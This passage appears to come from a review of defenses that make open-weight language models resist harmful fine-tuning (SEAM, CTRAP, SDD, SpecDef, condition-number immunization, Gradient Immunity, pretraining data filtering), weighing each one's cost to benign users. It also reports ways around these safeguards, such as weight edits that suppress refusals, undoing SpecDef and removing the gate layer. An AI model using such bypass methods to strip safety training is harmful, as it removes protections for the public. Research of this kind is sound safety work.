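This is some of the best evidence of adaptability for any defense covered so far. The fine-tuning data was entirely benign, every row includes an undefended model for comparison, and the tasks include two specialist fields. The losses are at most 1.5 points. However, the scores do not measure how many fine-tuning steps each model needed, and the undefended model already scored 45.8% on MMLU overall, so it may have had little to learn from the MMLU subjects.

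Other models lost more general capability at release. The score fell from 65.9% to 63.3% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 54.8% to 51.0% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 61.5% to 55.2% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The paper does not report benign fine-tuning for any of these, so the adaptability results come from a model that SEAM barely damaged. SEAM also protected the two newer Llama 3 models less completely. One attack on each succeeded, which Wang and colleagues define as harmfulness exceeding 10% while capability stays above 30%.

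SEAM normally uses Alpaca to compute the benign gradient, but Wang and colleagues also tested it with 4,000 math word problems from MathQA. The MathQA version had the same capability at release as the Alpaca version, 50.8%, and collapsed in much the same way under attack, falling to 40.4% at the middle learning rate in the table above and 26.3% at the highest. Opposing the harmful gradient to a benign gradient from math problems alone was therefore enough to make harmful training damage general abilities. That makes the defense easier to build, but the paper does not report how well the MathQA version learns permitted tasks.

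### CTRAP's simulated collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify what the ruined model should do. Like Booster, CTRAP simulates one harmful step during safety training. It then trains the model so that, after this step, it would answer ordinary conversation by repeating a fixed word such as "error":

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{collapse}}(\theta - \alpha g_H).$$

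$L_{\text{collapse}}$ is the model's loss when the correct next token is "error" in every context. The first term, computed at the unmodified weights on 5,000 refusals and 5,000 ordinary conversations, keeps the released model working normally. Safety training takes about 2.8 times as long as usual.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 500 benign examples per task with LoRA and compared CTRAP with ordinary safety training.

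| Model | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, CTRAP | AG News, ordinary | AG News, CTRAP | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.7% | 92.3% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 92.4% | 94.5% | 84.2% | 82.4% | 60.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.0% | 94.2% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 50.7% | 53.8% |

Both methods average 40.7% on GSM8K, but with a loss of three points on Qwen and a gain of three on Gemma. With 1,000 test problems, differences of this size could be chance.

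In the same experiment, ordinary safety training included normal conversations, and Booster's earlier 11-point advantage on SST-2 disappeared. Llama-2-7B scored 92.7% after ordinary safety training and 91.6% after Booster. This suggests that the earlier advantage came from comparing Booster with an undefended model that had learned to refuse too much.

Yi and colleagues report no general benchmark scores for the model at release, though lost general capability may be CTRAP's biggest drawback. When Zloczower and colleagues applied CTRAP to Zephyr-7B, another chat model, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 66.4% to 57.4% before any attack. They then trained the model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples at their highest learning rate. This raised its harmfulness score on StrongREJECT from 0.028 to 0.521 and lowered average accuracy to 50.1%, a smaller drop than CTRAP had already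 caused for every user.

The collapse was stronger in CTRAP's own tests, which used at most 500 harmful examples. After the longest of these attacks, 11.3% of Gemma's answers were harmful, compared with 65.5% after ordinary safety training. For Llama-2-7B the figures were 30.7% and 52.6%.

### SDD's irrelevant answers

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 8,000 harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions, then fine-tunes the model on the pairs in the usual way, without a simulated attack or gradient comparison. For example, a request for help with cyberbullying a child gets a short biography of J. K. Rowling. A filter replaces any answer close in meaning to the prompt.

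The reasoning behind SDD is that harmful training makes harmful answers more likely and whatever the model would otherwise have said less likely. If the model would otherwise have given a fluent, useful answer, the attacker is training it not to write that way. But the attacker trains it only on harmful prompts, so the model could stop answering questions about bombs with instructions for making coffee and still explain how to make coffee when asked. Refusals are fluent text too, and attackers routinely train them away without ruining the model. Chen and colleagues prove only that harmful training can lower general accuracy under some conditions, so the case for SDD depends on its experiments.

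They measured MMLU at release, after benign fine-tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and after harmful fine-tuning.

| Model | Undefended | SDD at release | SDD after benign training | SDD after harmful training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38.9% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.4% | 47.0% | 49.1% | 29.3% |

Llama-2-7B's seven-point gain at release probably comes from SDD's well-written answers, since the model had no previous instruction training. Scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell by at most half a point at release and rose slightly after benign training.

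Benign fine-tuning did not trigger the collapse in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This does not establish their broader conclusion that benign users will see no adverse effects, because they did not fine-tune an undefended model on ShareGPT for comparison, and MMLU does not measure how well a model learns conversation. The harmful run also lacks an undefended comparison, but SDD probably caused most of the drop, because harmful training hardly affected capability in SEAM's undefended models.

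With SDD, an ordinary user whose innocent question looks harmful may also receive an irrelevant biography instead of a refusal and assume the model is broken. Chen and colleagues built a variant that outputs a refusal before the irrelevant answer and has similar resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

### How an honest dataset could set off a collapse

Tamirisa and colleagues warned that restricted text in a benign user's data could damage a TAR model, and self-destruction makes such damage the purpose of the design. A rough calculation shows how much harmful material it might take. Suppose a share $p$ of a user's data produces the harmful gradient and the rest produces the benign one. Let $r$ be the length of the harmful gradient divided by that of the benign one, and let their cosine be $-k$. To first order, a training step raises the benign loss if

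$$p > \frac{1}{1 + kr}.$$

If the gradients have equal length and point in exactly opposite directions, harmful material must make up more than half of the data. If the harmful gradient is ten times longer and the cosine is −0.5, 17% is enough. SEAM's unlearning term may push models toward the second, more dangerous case, because examples with a high loss often have long gradients. AdamW rescales gradients, so these figures are only a guide.

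Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They mixed harmful examples into Alpaca in shares up to 20% and fine-tuned a SEAM model at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Capability barely changed, from 51.5% with no harmful data to 50.8% with 20%, although they describe a gradual loss as the share rises. Harmfulness reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. In another experiment, Alpaca had a fifth as much weight as the harmful data, which makes the harmful share about 83%, and capability fell to 44.6%. At this learning rate, the damage seems to begin at a harmful share somewhere between 20% and 83%.

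That is reassuring for a user whose data contains a few harmful examples, but the test was mild. Even purely harmful data lowered capability only to 42.7% at this learning rate, and nobody tested the mixture at the higher rates where SEAM models collapse completely. The benign examples also came from Alpaca, which SEAM had used as its benign reference, so they were especially likely to counteract the harmful ones. A company's contracts or laboratory notes might counteract them less.

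CTRAP's experiments varied the harmful share of an SST-2 dataset from 5% to 25%, but the results for these mixtures include only harmfulness, not SST-2 accuracy. A low harmfulness score could mean that the model still refused harmful requests and classified reviews normally, or that it had started repeating "error". Chen and colleagues report no test with mixed data.

Sensitive but harmless training data is a more realistic problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that look suspicious, paired with helpful answers. General capability rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. On a separate test, wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%, while the model still refused 98% of unsafe requests. So alarming words in a prompt do not trigger the collapse by themselves. But this run used LoRA, and in SEAM's tests, LoRA training on openly harmful data lowered capability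 only to between 43.6% and 48.6%. A LoRA run was therefore unlikely to reveal a complete collapse, though these results suggest that people who train LoRA adapters face less risk.

The medical and legal results in the earlier table are also encouraging, but they come from exam questions, and SEAM's harmful examples covered subjects such as animal abuse rather than dangerous biology. None of the three papers reports fine-tuning a protected model on cybersecurity or content-moderation data, or gradually adding dual-use text to a benign specialist dataset, so the risk to the users most likely to encounter it is unmeasured.

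When Wang and colleagues applied SEAM to a model using seven categories of harmful data and then attacked it with seven others, the model still collapsed at high learning rates. This helps against attackers, but it also means that a user could not rule out a collapse by avoiding the subjects on a developer's list.

The form of the data probably matters too. A moderation dataset might contain an abusive post as the prompt and a label such as "harassment" as the answer. Many training programs compute the loss only on answers, in which case the model would not be trained to write abuse. If the same company trained the model on raw posts to teach it current slang, the gradient could look much more like one from an attacker's training.

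A complete collapse would be obvious, but Wang and colleagues could not repair one. Training the collapsed model for 50 passes over 10,000 examples raised its capability from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. An honest user could download the original model again, but would lose the training run and still have to find the examples that caused the collapse. Partial damage is easier to miss, because a user who checks only whether the model has learned the company's task might deploy it without noticing that it has become several points worse at other tasks.

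### Whether the opposition lasts

SEAM sets the angle between the gradients at the released weights, but a collapse takes many steps. Over $T$ small harmful steps, the benign loss changes by about

$$-\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \langle g_H(\theta_t),\, g_B(\theta_t)\rangle.$$

Only the first term uses the released weights. After one harmful step, the inner product itself changes by roughly

$$-\eta\left(g_H^\top H_B\, g_H + g_B^\top H_H\, g_H\right),$$

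where $H_B$ and $H_H$ are the Hessians of the two losses. If the benign loss curves upward along the attacker's path, its contribution makes the opposition stronger, and the damage can accelerate. The harmful loss can pull the other way: as the model learns the harmful answers, that gradient shrinks or turns, and the damage may stop while the model is still useful. SEAM's objective controls the angle at each point it visits during safety training, but it does not control these curvatures along a user's later path.

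In SEAM's own tests, the harmful and benign gradients stayed opposed long enough for harmful training to collapse the model. Training at a very low learning rate of $10^{-6}$ left capability at 45.5% after 2,500 harmful steps and 25.7% after 50,000. Adding a term meant to realign the gradients did not prevent the collapse.

Other evidence is less favorable. Zloczower and colleagues trained six protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including CTRAP and SDD, on harmful data for three passes at their highest learning rate. All six ended with StrongREJECT harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Scores that high show that the CTRAP and SDD models were not producing gibberish. They did not test SEAM, but *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) includes it among the defenses it challenges. Wang and colleagues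 themselves report an attack that avoids SEAM's trap by editing the weights directly to suppress refusals, with no harmful training. The attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the SEAM model, compared with 99% for the undefended one. Further training on varied refusals lowered the success rate on the SEAM model to 36%.

Benign training also changes the weights, which may or may not weaken the trap. None of the three papers reports attacking a protected model after fine-tuning it on a large permitted task. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned copy of a SEAM model therefore cannot know whether it still resists harmful training, or whether their own data could make it collapse.

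## Slowing or blocking training for all data, chosen tasks or chosen inputs

SEAM changes the direction of a model's gradients. A developer can also change the curvature of the loss, which limits how large a step anyone can take in training. The least selective version stops all fine-tuning, harmful or benign. Other methods try to slow only chosen tasks or to block learning only from chosen inputs. These interfere less with benign fine-tuning, but they depend on stronger assumptions about the data and about what users leave in place.

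### How curvature limits the learning rate

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Take a model with a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{c}{2}w^2$, which has curvature $c$ everywhere. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w' = w - \eta c w = (1-\eta c)\,w.$$

With $\eta = 1/c$, the weight reaches the minimum at zero in one step. When $\eta$ is between $1/c$ and $2/c$, the weight overshoots the minimum but still gets closer with each step. Above $2/c$, training diverges because each step lands farther from the minimum than the last, and the loss grows without limit.

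A real model has billions of weights and usually one learning rate, so the direction with the sharpest curvature limits the learning rate for all the others. If one direction has curvature 10,000 and another has curvature 1, the learning rate has to stay below 0.0002. At 0.0001, each step closes 0.01% of the remaining distance along the flatter direction, so halving that distance takes about 6,900 steps.

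Optimization theory describes the sharpest curvature with the smoothness constant $\Lambda$, the smallest number for which

$$\lVert \nabla L(\theta) - \nabla L(\theta')\rVert \le \Lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

for any two settings of the weights. Accelerated gradient descent, which carries some momentum from one step to the next, has the best general guarantee of any method that uses only gradients. On a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the minimum loss after

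$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the minimum. If $\Lambda$ rises 10,000-fold, this number rises about 100-fold.

The bound gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a particular training run may need far fewer. It also assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have. The bound is best read as a reason to expect slower training, but experiments have to confirm that it is slower.

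Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, reject two other ways to lengthen training, which leaves curvature. A developer could look for weights from which gradient descent cannot escape, but such weights are rare and hard to find. The developer could also move the model farther from good solutions, but a pretrained model already starts close to good solutions for many tasks, and attempts to increase the distance have not worked well.

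### Spectral deformation slows everyone

Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), sharpens the loss without changing what the model computes. It uses the fact that any weight matrix is a rotation, then a stretch along each of several axes, then another rotation. This is written $\theta_i = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the amounts of stretch, called singular values.

SpecDef multiplies the largest few singular values by a number $\alpha$, which turns $\Sigma$ into $\tilde\Sigma$. It then inserts an extra layer that cancels the change:

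$$\underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde\Sigma^{-1}U^\top}_{\text{added layer}}\ \underbrace{U\tilde\Sigma V^\top}_{\text{deformed layer}} = U\Sigma V^\top = \theta_i.$$

With single numbers in place of matrices, it is easy to see why this affects training. Suppose a model computes $y = wx$, and a developer rewrites this as $y = c\,b\,x$ with $b = \alpha w$ and $c = 1/\alpha$. The output is the same as before. But if the loss is $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$ for some target $t$, its curvature along $c$ is now

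$$(\alpha w x)^2,$$

so a multiplier of 1,000 raises that curvature a millionfold. AdamW's rescaling does not avoid the problem, because each step still changes $c$ by about $\eta$, which shifts the output by $\eta\alpha wx$.

SpecDef takes very little compute. Rosati and colleagues deformed ten layers of the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model in under 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks. SpecDef also does almost no damage to the model's general performance at release. With multipliers from 1,000 to a billion, scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks changed by at most one point.

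In the main experiments, they deformed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. In one test, they took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and retrained it on WMDP's biosecurity questions. Each run stopped when accuracy on held-out questions passed 60% or when the model diverged, which they defined as a doubling of its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text).

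| Multiplier | Final accuracy, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Final accuracy, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | Runs that diverged, all five learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no deformation) | 61.6% | 65.8% | none |
| 1,000 | 42.4% | 24.3% | all, except some at $10^{-6}$ |
| 2,500 | 30.5% | 22.1% | all |
| 10,000 | 20.4% | 21.7% | all |

At a multiplier of 10,000, the runs diverged within about ten steps. Training the model to answer harmful questions was harder to stop, and not all runs diverged until the multiplier reached one million. Three optimizers designed to cope with uneven curvature did not get around the defense once the multiplier was large enough.

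The lowest learning rate in these tests is close to the lowest useful one. Without the deformation, training at rates below $10^{-6}$ never reached the target within 510 steps. SpecDef therefore pushes the stable learning rate into a range where the updates are too small for the model to learn anything, which is a stronger effect than lengthening training.

### What this means for a benign user

The mechanism works the same way whether or not the data is harmful. In the small example, the curvature doesn't depend on the target $t$, and the multiplier raises the curvature for any nonzero input. A hospital teaching the model its record format would face the same problem as an attacker. Rosati and colleagues define the control as global, meaning that it covers all data distributions, and they list as a limitation that it prevents training on any of them.

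The paper doesn't test fine-tuning a deformed language model on a permitted task. The closest experiment is a toy problem in an appendix, in which a very small network learns to classify points on two intertwined spirals. The experimenters tuned the optimizers separately for the original and deformed networks. With Adam, the deformation lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 64.8% (guessing gives 50%) and the best learning rate from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-7}$. With K-FAC, an optimizer that estimates curvature and did best on the original network, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.6%.

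In an image experiment, an unprotected generator that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh regained it within ten passes over a small set of pictures, while the SpecDef version had not regained it after 50. The paper treats this retraining as an attack, but many ordinary users also want to teach a model a painting style.

LoRA did not bypass the defense in the tests on gpt-oss. The experimenters trained adapters on harmful data at three learning rates, and every run diverged with a multiplier of 10,000.

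A small multiplier can speed training up, because it enlarges gradients without making the steps unstable. When Rosati and colleagues applied a 10x multiplier to 20 layers of Llama-3-8B, the model reached 60% on the biosecurity questions in 20 steps instead of 100. As the multiplier grows, training gets faster and then breaks down. No setting in the experiments gave a useful compromise between resisting attackers and leaving benign users room to fine-tune.

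Rosati and colleagues also tried quantization as a possible attack, but left out the results because it immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability. Four-bit storage allows only 16 values for each weight, so when parts of a matrix are thousands of times larger than the rest, the rounding errors are large too. These errors spread in every direction, while the added layer shrinks only the few directions that the developer enlarged. The remaining errors can then overwhelm the model's normal signals. This hinders attackers, but it also affects anyone who only wants to run the model on a laptop.

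The added layers also use memory. Five of them use little, but deforming every layer of a 360-million-parameter model increased its size to 876 million parameters.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows about this kind of control can undo it with overhead linear in model size. They therefore recommend SpecDef only where there is no determined adversary, for example to keep users from removing refusals by accident. But it would do so only by preventing the fine-tuning those users wanted. Since a skilled attacker can get past the defense, it most reliably stops people with harmless tasks and no special knowledge of optimization.

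### Conditioning two tasks differently

Blocking training on every task is unnecessary if a developer can sharpen the loss for one task and smooth it for another. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyze when this is possible. They use the condition number, which is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}.$$

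When the matrix is the Hessian of a bowl-shaped loss, $\kappa$ compares the sharpest direction with the flattest. After $t$ steps of gradient descent, the squared distance to the best weights is at most

$$\left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)^t$$

times what it was at the start. With $\kappa = 10$, seven steps are enough to halve the squared distance. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the same guarantee needs about 690.

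Zheng and colleagues study a simple kind of fine-tuning called linear probing, in which the user freezes the model and trains only a linear layer on top of it. In their analysis the frozen model is linear too, a single matrix $\theta$. If $X_H$ holds the inputs of the harmful task and the loss is squared error, the Hessian for the new layer is, up to a constant factor,

$$H_H = \theta^\top K_H\,\theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H.$$

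$K_H$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how they vary and which features vary together. The permitted task has its own covariance matrix $K_P$ and Hessian $H_P$, but the two tasks share $\theta$.

Their definition of an immunized model has three requirements. The condition number of the harmful task must be much larger with $\theta$ than when training on the raw inputs. The condition number of the permitted task must be no larger than with the raw inputs. The model must also still perform well on the permitted task. The second requirement makes adaptability part of the definition, whereas TAR's objective does not include it.

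Whether such a $\theta$ exists depends on how the two sets of inputs vary. Suppose the permitted inputs vary mostly along a horizontal axis and the harmful ones mostly along a vertical axis:

$$K_P = \begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&100\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both tasks start with a condition number of 100. If $\theta$ shrinks the horizontal axis tenfold, the permitted task's condition number falls to 1, the lowest possible value, and the harmful task's rises to 10,000. Under the same guarantee, an attacker would then need roughly a hundred times as many steps as before, and a benign user would need fewer.

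If the two covariance matrices are the same, no $\theta$ can separate the tasks, because it affects both Hessians in the same way. Zheng and colleagues describe the general case using the angles between the two matrices' singular vectors, the axes along which the inputs vary. If those axes match perfectly in order of importance, no $\theta$ can maximize one Hessian's condition number while minimizing the other's.

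The definitions also imply a limit on how far the two can diverge, provided that $K_P$ is invertible:

$$\kappa(H_H) \le \kappa\!\left(K_P^{-1/2}K_H K_P^{-1/2}\right)\kappa(H_P).$$

The first factor on the right depends only on the data. It is 10,000 in the example above and 1 when the covariances are equal. When it is close to 1, a developer who makes the harmful task hard to learn must make the permitted task almost as hard. As with overlapping gradients, benign users in fields close to the forbidden subject would probably lose the most.

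The covariance doesn't depend on labels, so two tasks with the same inputs but different labels have identical Hessians, and this method cannot distinguish them. MLAC could distinguish such tasks in a small-scale test on biographies.

### An algorithm for chosen tasks

To find a suitable $\theta$, Zheng and colleagues add two terms to the ordinary training loss. For a matrix $S$ with $p$ singular values, all of them nonzero, the terms are

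$$R_{\text{well}}(S) = \tfrac12\sigma_{\max}^2 - \tfrac{1}{2p}\sum_i\sigma_i^2, \qquad
R_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2p}\sum_i\sigma_i^2 - \tfrac12\sigma_{\min}^2}.$$

$R_{\text{well}}$ is half the gap between the largest and average squared singular values, so it is zero when all singular values are equal. $R_{\text{ill}}$ gets smaller as the smallest singular value falls further below the average. Training minimizes $R_{\text{well}}$ on the permitted task's Hessian and $R_{\text{ill}}$ on the harmful task's. Under mild conditions and with small enough steps, minimizing either term alone is guaranteed to move its condition number in the intended direction.

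Zheng and colleagues report that this worked for linear models on regression and image classification, and also for two common types of deep image network, ResNet and ViT, which the theory does not cover. However, Li, Wang and colleagues tested four immunization methods, including this one, and found that none gives reliable protection (*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, 2026).

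Even if the protection held, the definition guarantees little for users of an open-weight language model. The only permitted task it covers is the one used in pretraining. A user's new task has its own covariance matrix, which may be closer to the harmful task's, and the objective does nothing to keep that new task easy to learn. People who adapt language models also usually train an adapter or the full weights, which changes the features that linear probing leaves frozen.

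### Blocking gradients from chosen inputs

A defense could be even more selective if it recognized individual harmful examples during training and ignored them. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind Booster) adds a layer to the model that is meant to do this. Harmful examples would pass forward through the layer normally, but their gradients would not reach the weights before it.

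They first run a set of harmful questions and answers through the model and collect the hidden states after its last Transformer layer. Then they find the directions perpendicular to all of these states, which together form the null space. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the null space, multiplying a hidden state by $W = VV^\top$ keeps only the part of it in the null space. For any harmful state $h$ from the set, written as a row vector, $hW = 0$.

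The new layer multiplies each hidden state by a number that depends on the state itself:

$$O(h) = s\,h, \qquad s = hWh^\top.$$

If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient that passes back to $h$ is

$$2\,(G h^\top)\,hW + s\,G.$$

Both terms vanish when $hW = 0$, so a harmful example from the set teaches the earlier layers nothing.

The layer also distorts the model's normal operation, so Huang and colleagues follow it with an "inverse adapter" that recovers the original state from $y = O(h)$:

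$$h = y\,(yWy^\top)^{-1/3}.$$

This works only if $s$ is not exactly zero. In practice, the method uses directions in which the harmful states are very small but not zero, so the inverse nearly always exists. Forward behavior then stays almost unchanged. On 500 benign examples, every protected model had the same most likely next token as the original, and accuracy on Alpaca questions did not change.

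But an exact inverse also undoes the gradient blocking. The two layers together return $h$ unchanged, and a function that returns its input passes gradients back unchanged as well. The blocking therefore has to come from an explicit rule in the training code, which Huang and colleagues call a backward gate. It computes

$$r(h) = \frac{\lVert hW\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

and sets the gradient to zero whenever $r(h)$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. The null space supplies a score for how much an input resembles the known harmful ones, and the gate acts on that score.

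### False blocking

The threshold determines how much of benign users' data the gate blocks. In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues set it to the highest score of any harmful example in their reference set, so that the gate blocked all of them. They did this for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three sources of harmful data. With two of the sources, the gate blocked no safe examples. With the third, BeaverTails, a large collection of harmful and harmless questions and answers, it blocked 21% of safe examples for Qwen and 31% for Llama.

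A blocked example has no effect on the layers before the gate, but it doesn't crash the training run or slow down training on the rest of the data. A user whose dataset loses 31% of its examples this way would see training proceed normally and might never learn that those examples had been blocked. The gate blocks the examples that look most like harmful ones, and for a content moderator or a toxicologist those may be the examples that matter most.

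After harmful fine-tuning, the protected models complied with harmful requests exactly as often as before, while the unprotected Llama model's compliance rose from 3.5% to 78% on BeaverTails. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the attacker trained on examples that the developer had already used to set the gate's threshold. The gate blocked all of these examples, so the attack had no gradients with which to change the model.

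Covering more kinds of harmful data also blocks more safe data. Each new example adds directions to the set of harmful states, until no direction is at right angles to all of them. An exact null space disappeared after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and the dataset. An approximate null space lasts longer. With the threshold set to block 95% of the harmful examples, all the safe data got through when the set had about 200 harmful examples, but only a little over 60% got through when it had 500. Five hundred examples is a small sample of what a developer might want to keep out of a model.

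### Benign training moves the gate

Huang and colleagues also trained the protected models on Alpaca for four passes, updating only the last five Transformer layers. In five of the six settings, at least 95% of safe examples got through the gate at every checkpoint, and in the hardest setting, more than 75% did. They retuned the threshold at each checkpoint so that it kept blocking 95% of harmful examples, which a developer could not do after release. They report no scores for what the models learned, though learning was probably close to normal because the gate does not alter the gradients it lets through.

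A second experiment kept the threshold fixed, as it would be in a released model. It trained Qwen3-14B on benign data that differed from the data used to set the threshold.

| Learning rate of the benign training | Safe examples let through afterward | Harmful examples blocked afterward |
|---|---|---|
| No shift in the data (reference) | 79% | 100% |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 78% | 100% |
| $4\times10^{-5}$ | 59% | 100% |
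| $3\times10^{-4}$ | 100% | 0% |

Benign training changes the hidden states, and the fixed threshold no longer fits them. At the middle rate, which the main experiments also used, the gate ended up blocking 41% of safe examples. A user who trained the model in several rounds would find it harder to teach each time. At the highest rate, the gate stopped working altogether, so someone with no harmful intent could switch off the protection without noticing.

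### Whether users leave the layer in place

This protection depends on users keeping the gate. Huang and colleagues assume a "partially protected" release, in which most weights are open but the developer has somehow secured the new layer, and they exclude attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain it. That exclusion may be reasonable for such a release, but users of an ordinary open-weight model can do any of these things because they control both the architecture and the training code.

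The researchers suggest merging the layer into the next block of the model so that removing it would take some retraining. They describe their attempt as a preliminary feasibility check, and it does not yet reproduce the protected model's behavior across the full range of hidden states.

False blocking also gives honest users a reason to remove the layer, and any of them could then share the unlocked model.

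## Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also keep a model from learning about a hazardous field by deleting text about it before pretraining. Users then have no gate or extra layer to remove. Because nothing in the training objective makes gradients conflict, sharpens the loss or scrambles activations, fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task should work as it would on any other model.

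Among benign users, filtering mainly hinders those who work in the missing field. For a task far from that field, the filtered model should need about as many training steps as an unfiltered one, as Rosati and colleagues' trainability condition requires. For a task within it, both benign users and attackers first have to teach the model what the filter left out. Increasing tamper resistance this way therefore delays a biologist doing benign work by roughly as much as it delays an attacker.

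### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. Their filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need another check. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to delete. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

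The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and deletes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the final phase. The weak version uses the classifier in the final phase only, which cut the share deleted in that phase to 5.0%. The classifier therefore cleared almost half of the documents the blocklist had caught there, which suggests that a keyword filter removes a lot of harmless science.

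The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks, with no notable loss on high-school and college biology questions. To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used stricter versions of WMDP's biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original. One version never shows the model the alternatives side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

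The attacks fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models resisted the attacks more than ten times as long as models with circuit breaking, a post-training defense that redirects a model's activations on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, since building WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000.

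### Whether unrelated fine-tuning works as usual

*Deep Ignorance* tests whether safeguards survive benign fine-tuning by training each model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings as in the attacks. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The test does not compare how well the filtered and unfiltered models learned the articles, so the claim that filtered models adapt normally is still an inference from how filtering works.

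*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides better evidence. Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of the pretraining data, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field, while trying to keep biology. For one model, they removed whole documents. For others, they filtered only the medical tokens, either by replacing them with a placeholder or by letting the model read them without training it to predict them.

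Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, on 122,000 question-answering examples and, separately, on 460,000 conversations. Afterward, the filtered models answered multiple-choice questions outside biology and medicine about as well as the unfiltered model, and their replies to general instructions were very slightly worse. Both datasets are much larger than the 1,000 examples typical of the alignment-stage papers, and the experiments include an undefended model for comparison. However, Rathi and Radford report only final scores, so a filtered model could have learned more slowly without anyone noticing, and the conversation results come from one run per model.

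The model trained on data with whole documents removed did badly on one later task, in which the experimenters trained the chat models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders learned the task better than the unfiltered model, refusing medical questions about twice as often with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model did better when the refusal was a single special token instead of a sentence, so the problem may lie partly in how it learned to phrase refusals. A model can pass general benchmarks and still have trouble learning a distinction that involves the missing field.

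### Damage to neighboring subjects

A filter has to separate hazardous science from harmless science, and it removes some harmless knowledge in the process. In Rathi and Radford's data, the document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to their token-level labels. Deleting tokens instead of whole documents preserved more ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability.

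Token filtering also reduced medical knowledge far more than document filtering did. The largest model trained with placeholders for the filtered tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. However, token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions, though it did not affect scores in other sciences or the humanities.

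An Anthropic experiment found a similar pattern with weapons-related text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on their tests of prose, code, math, general knowledge, or harmless chemistry and biology. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its accuracy above chance. But the drop was less than three percentage points, and a filter that removes so little knowledge would be expected to do little damage elsewhere. When the team made the filter too aggressive, performance fell most on harmless chemistry and biology.

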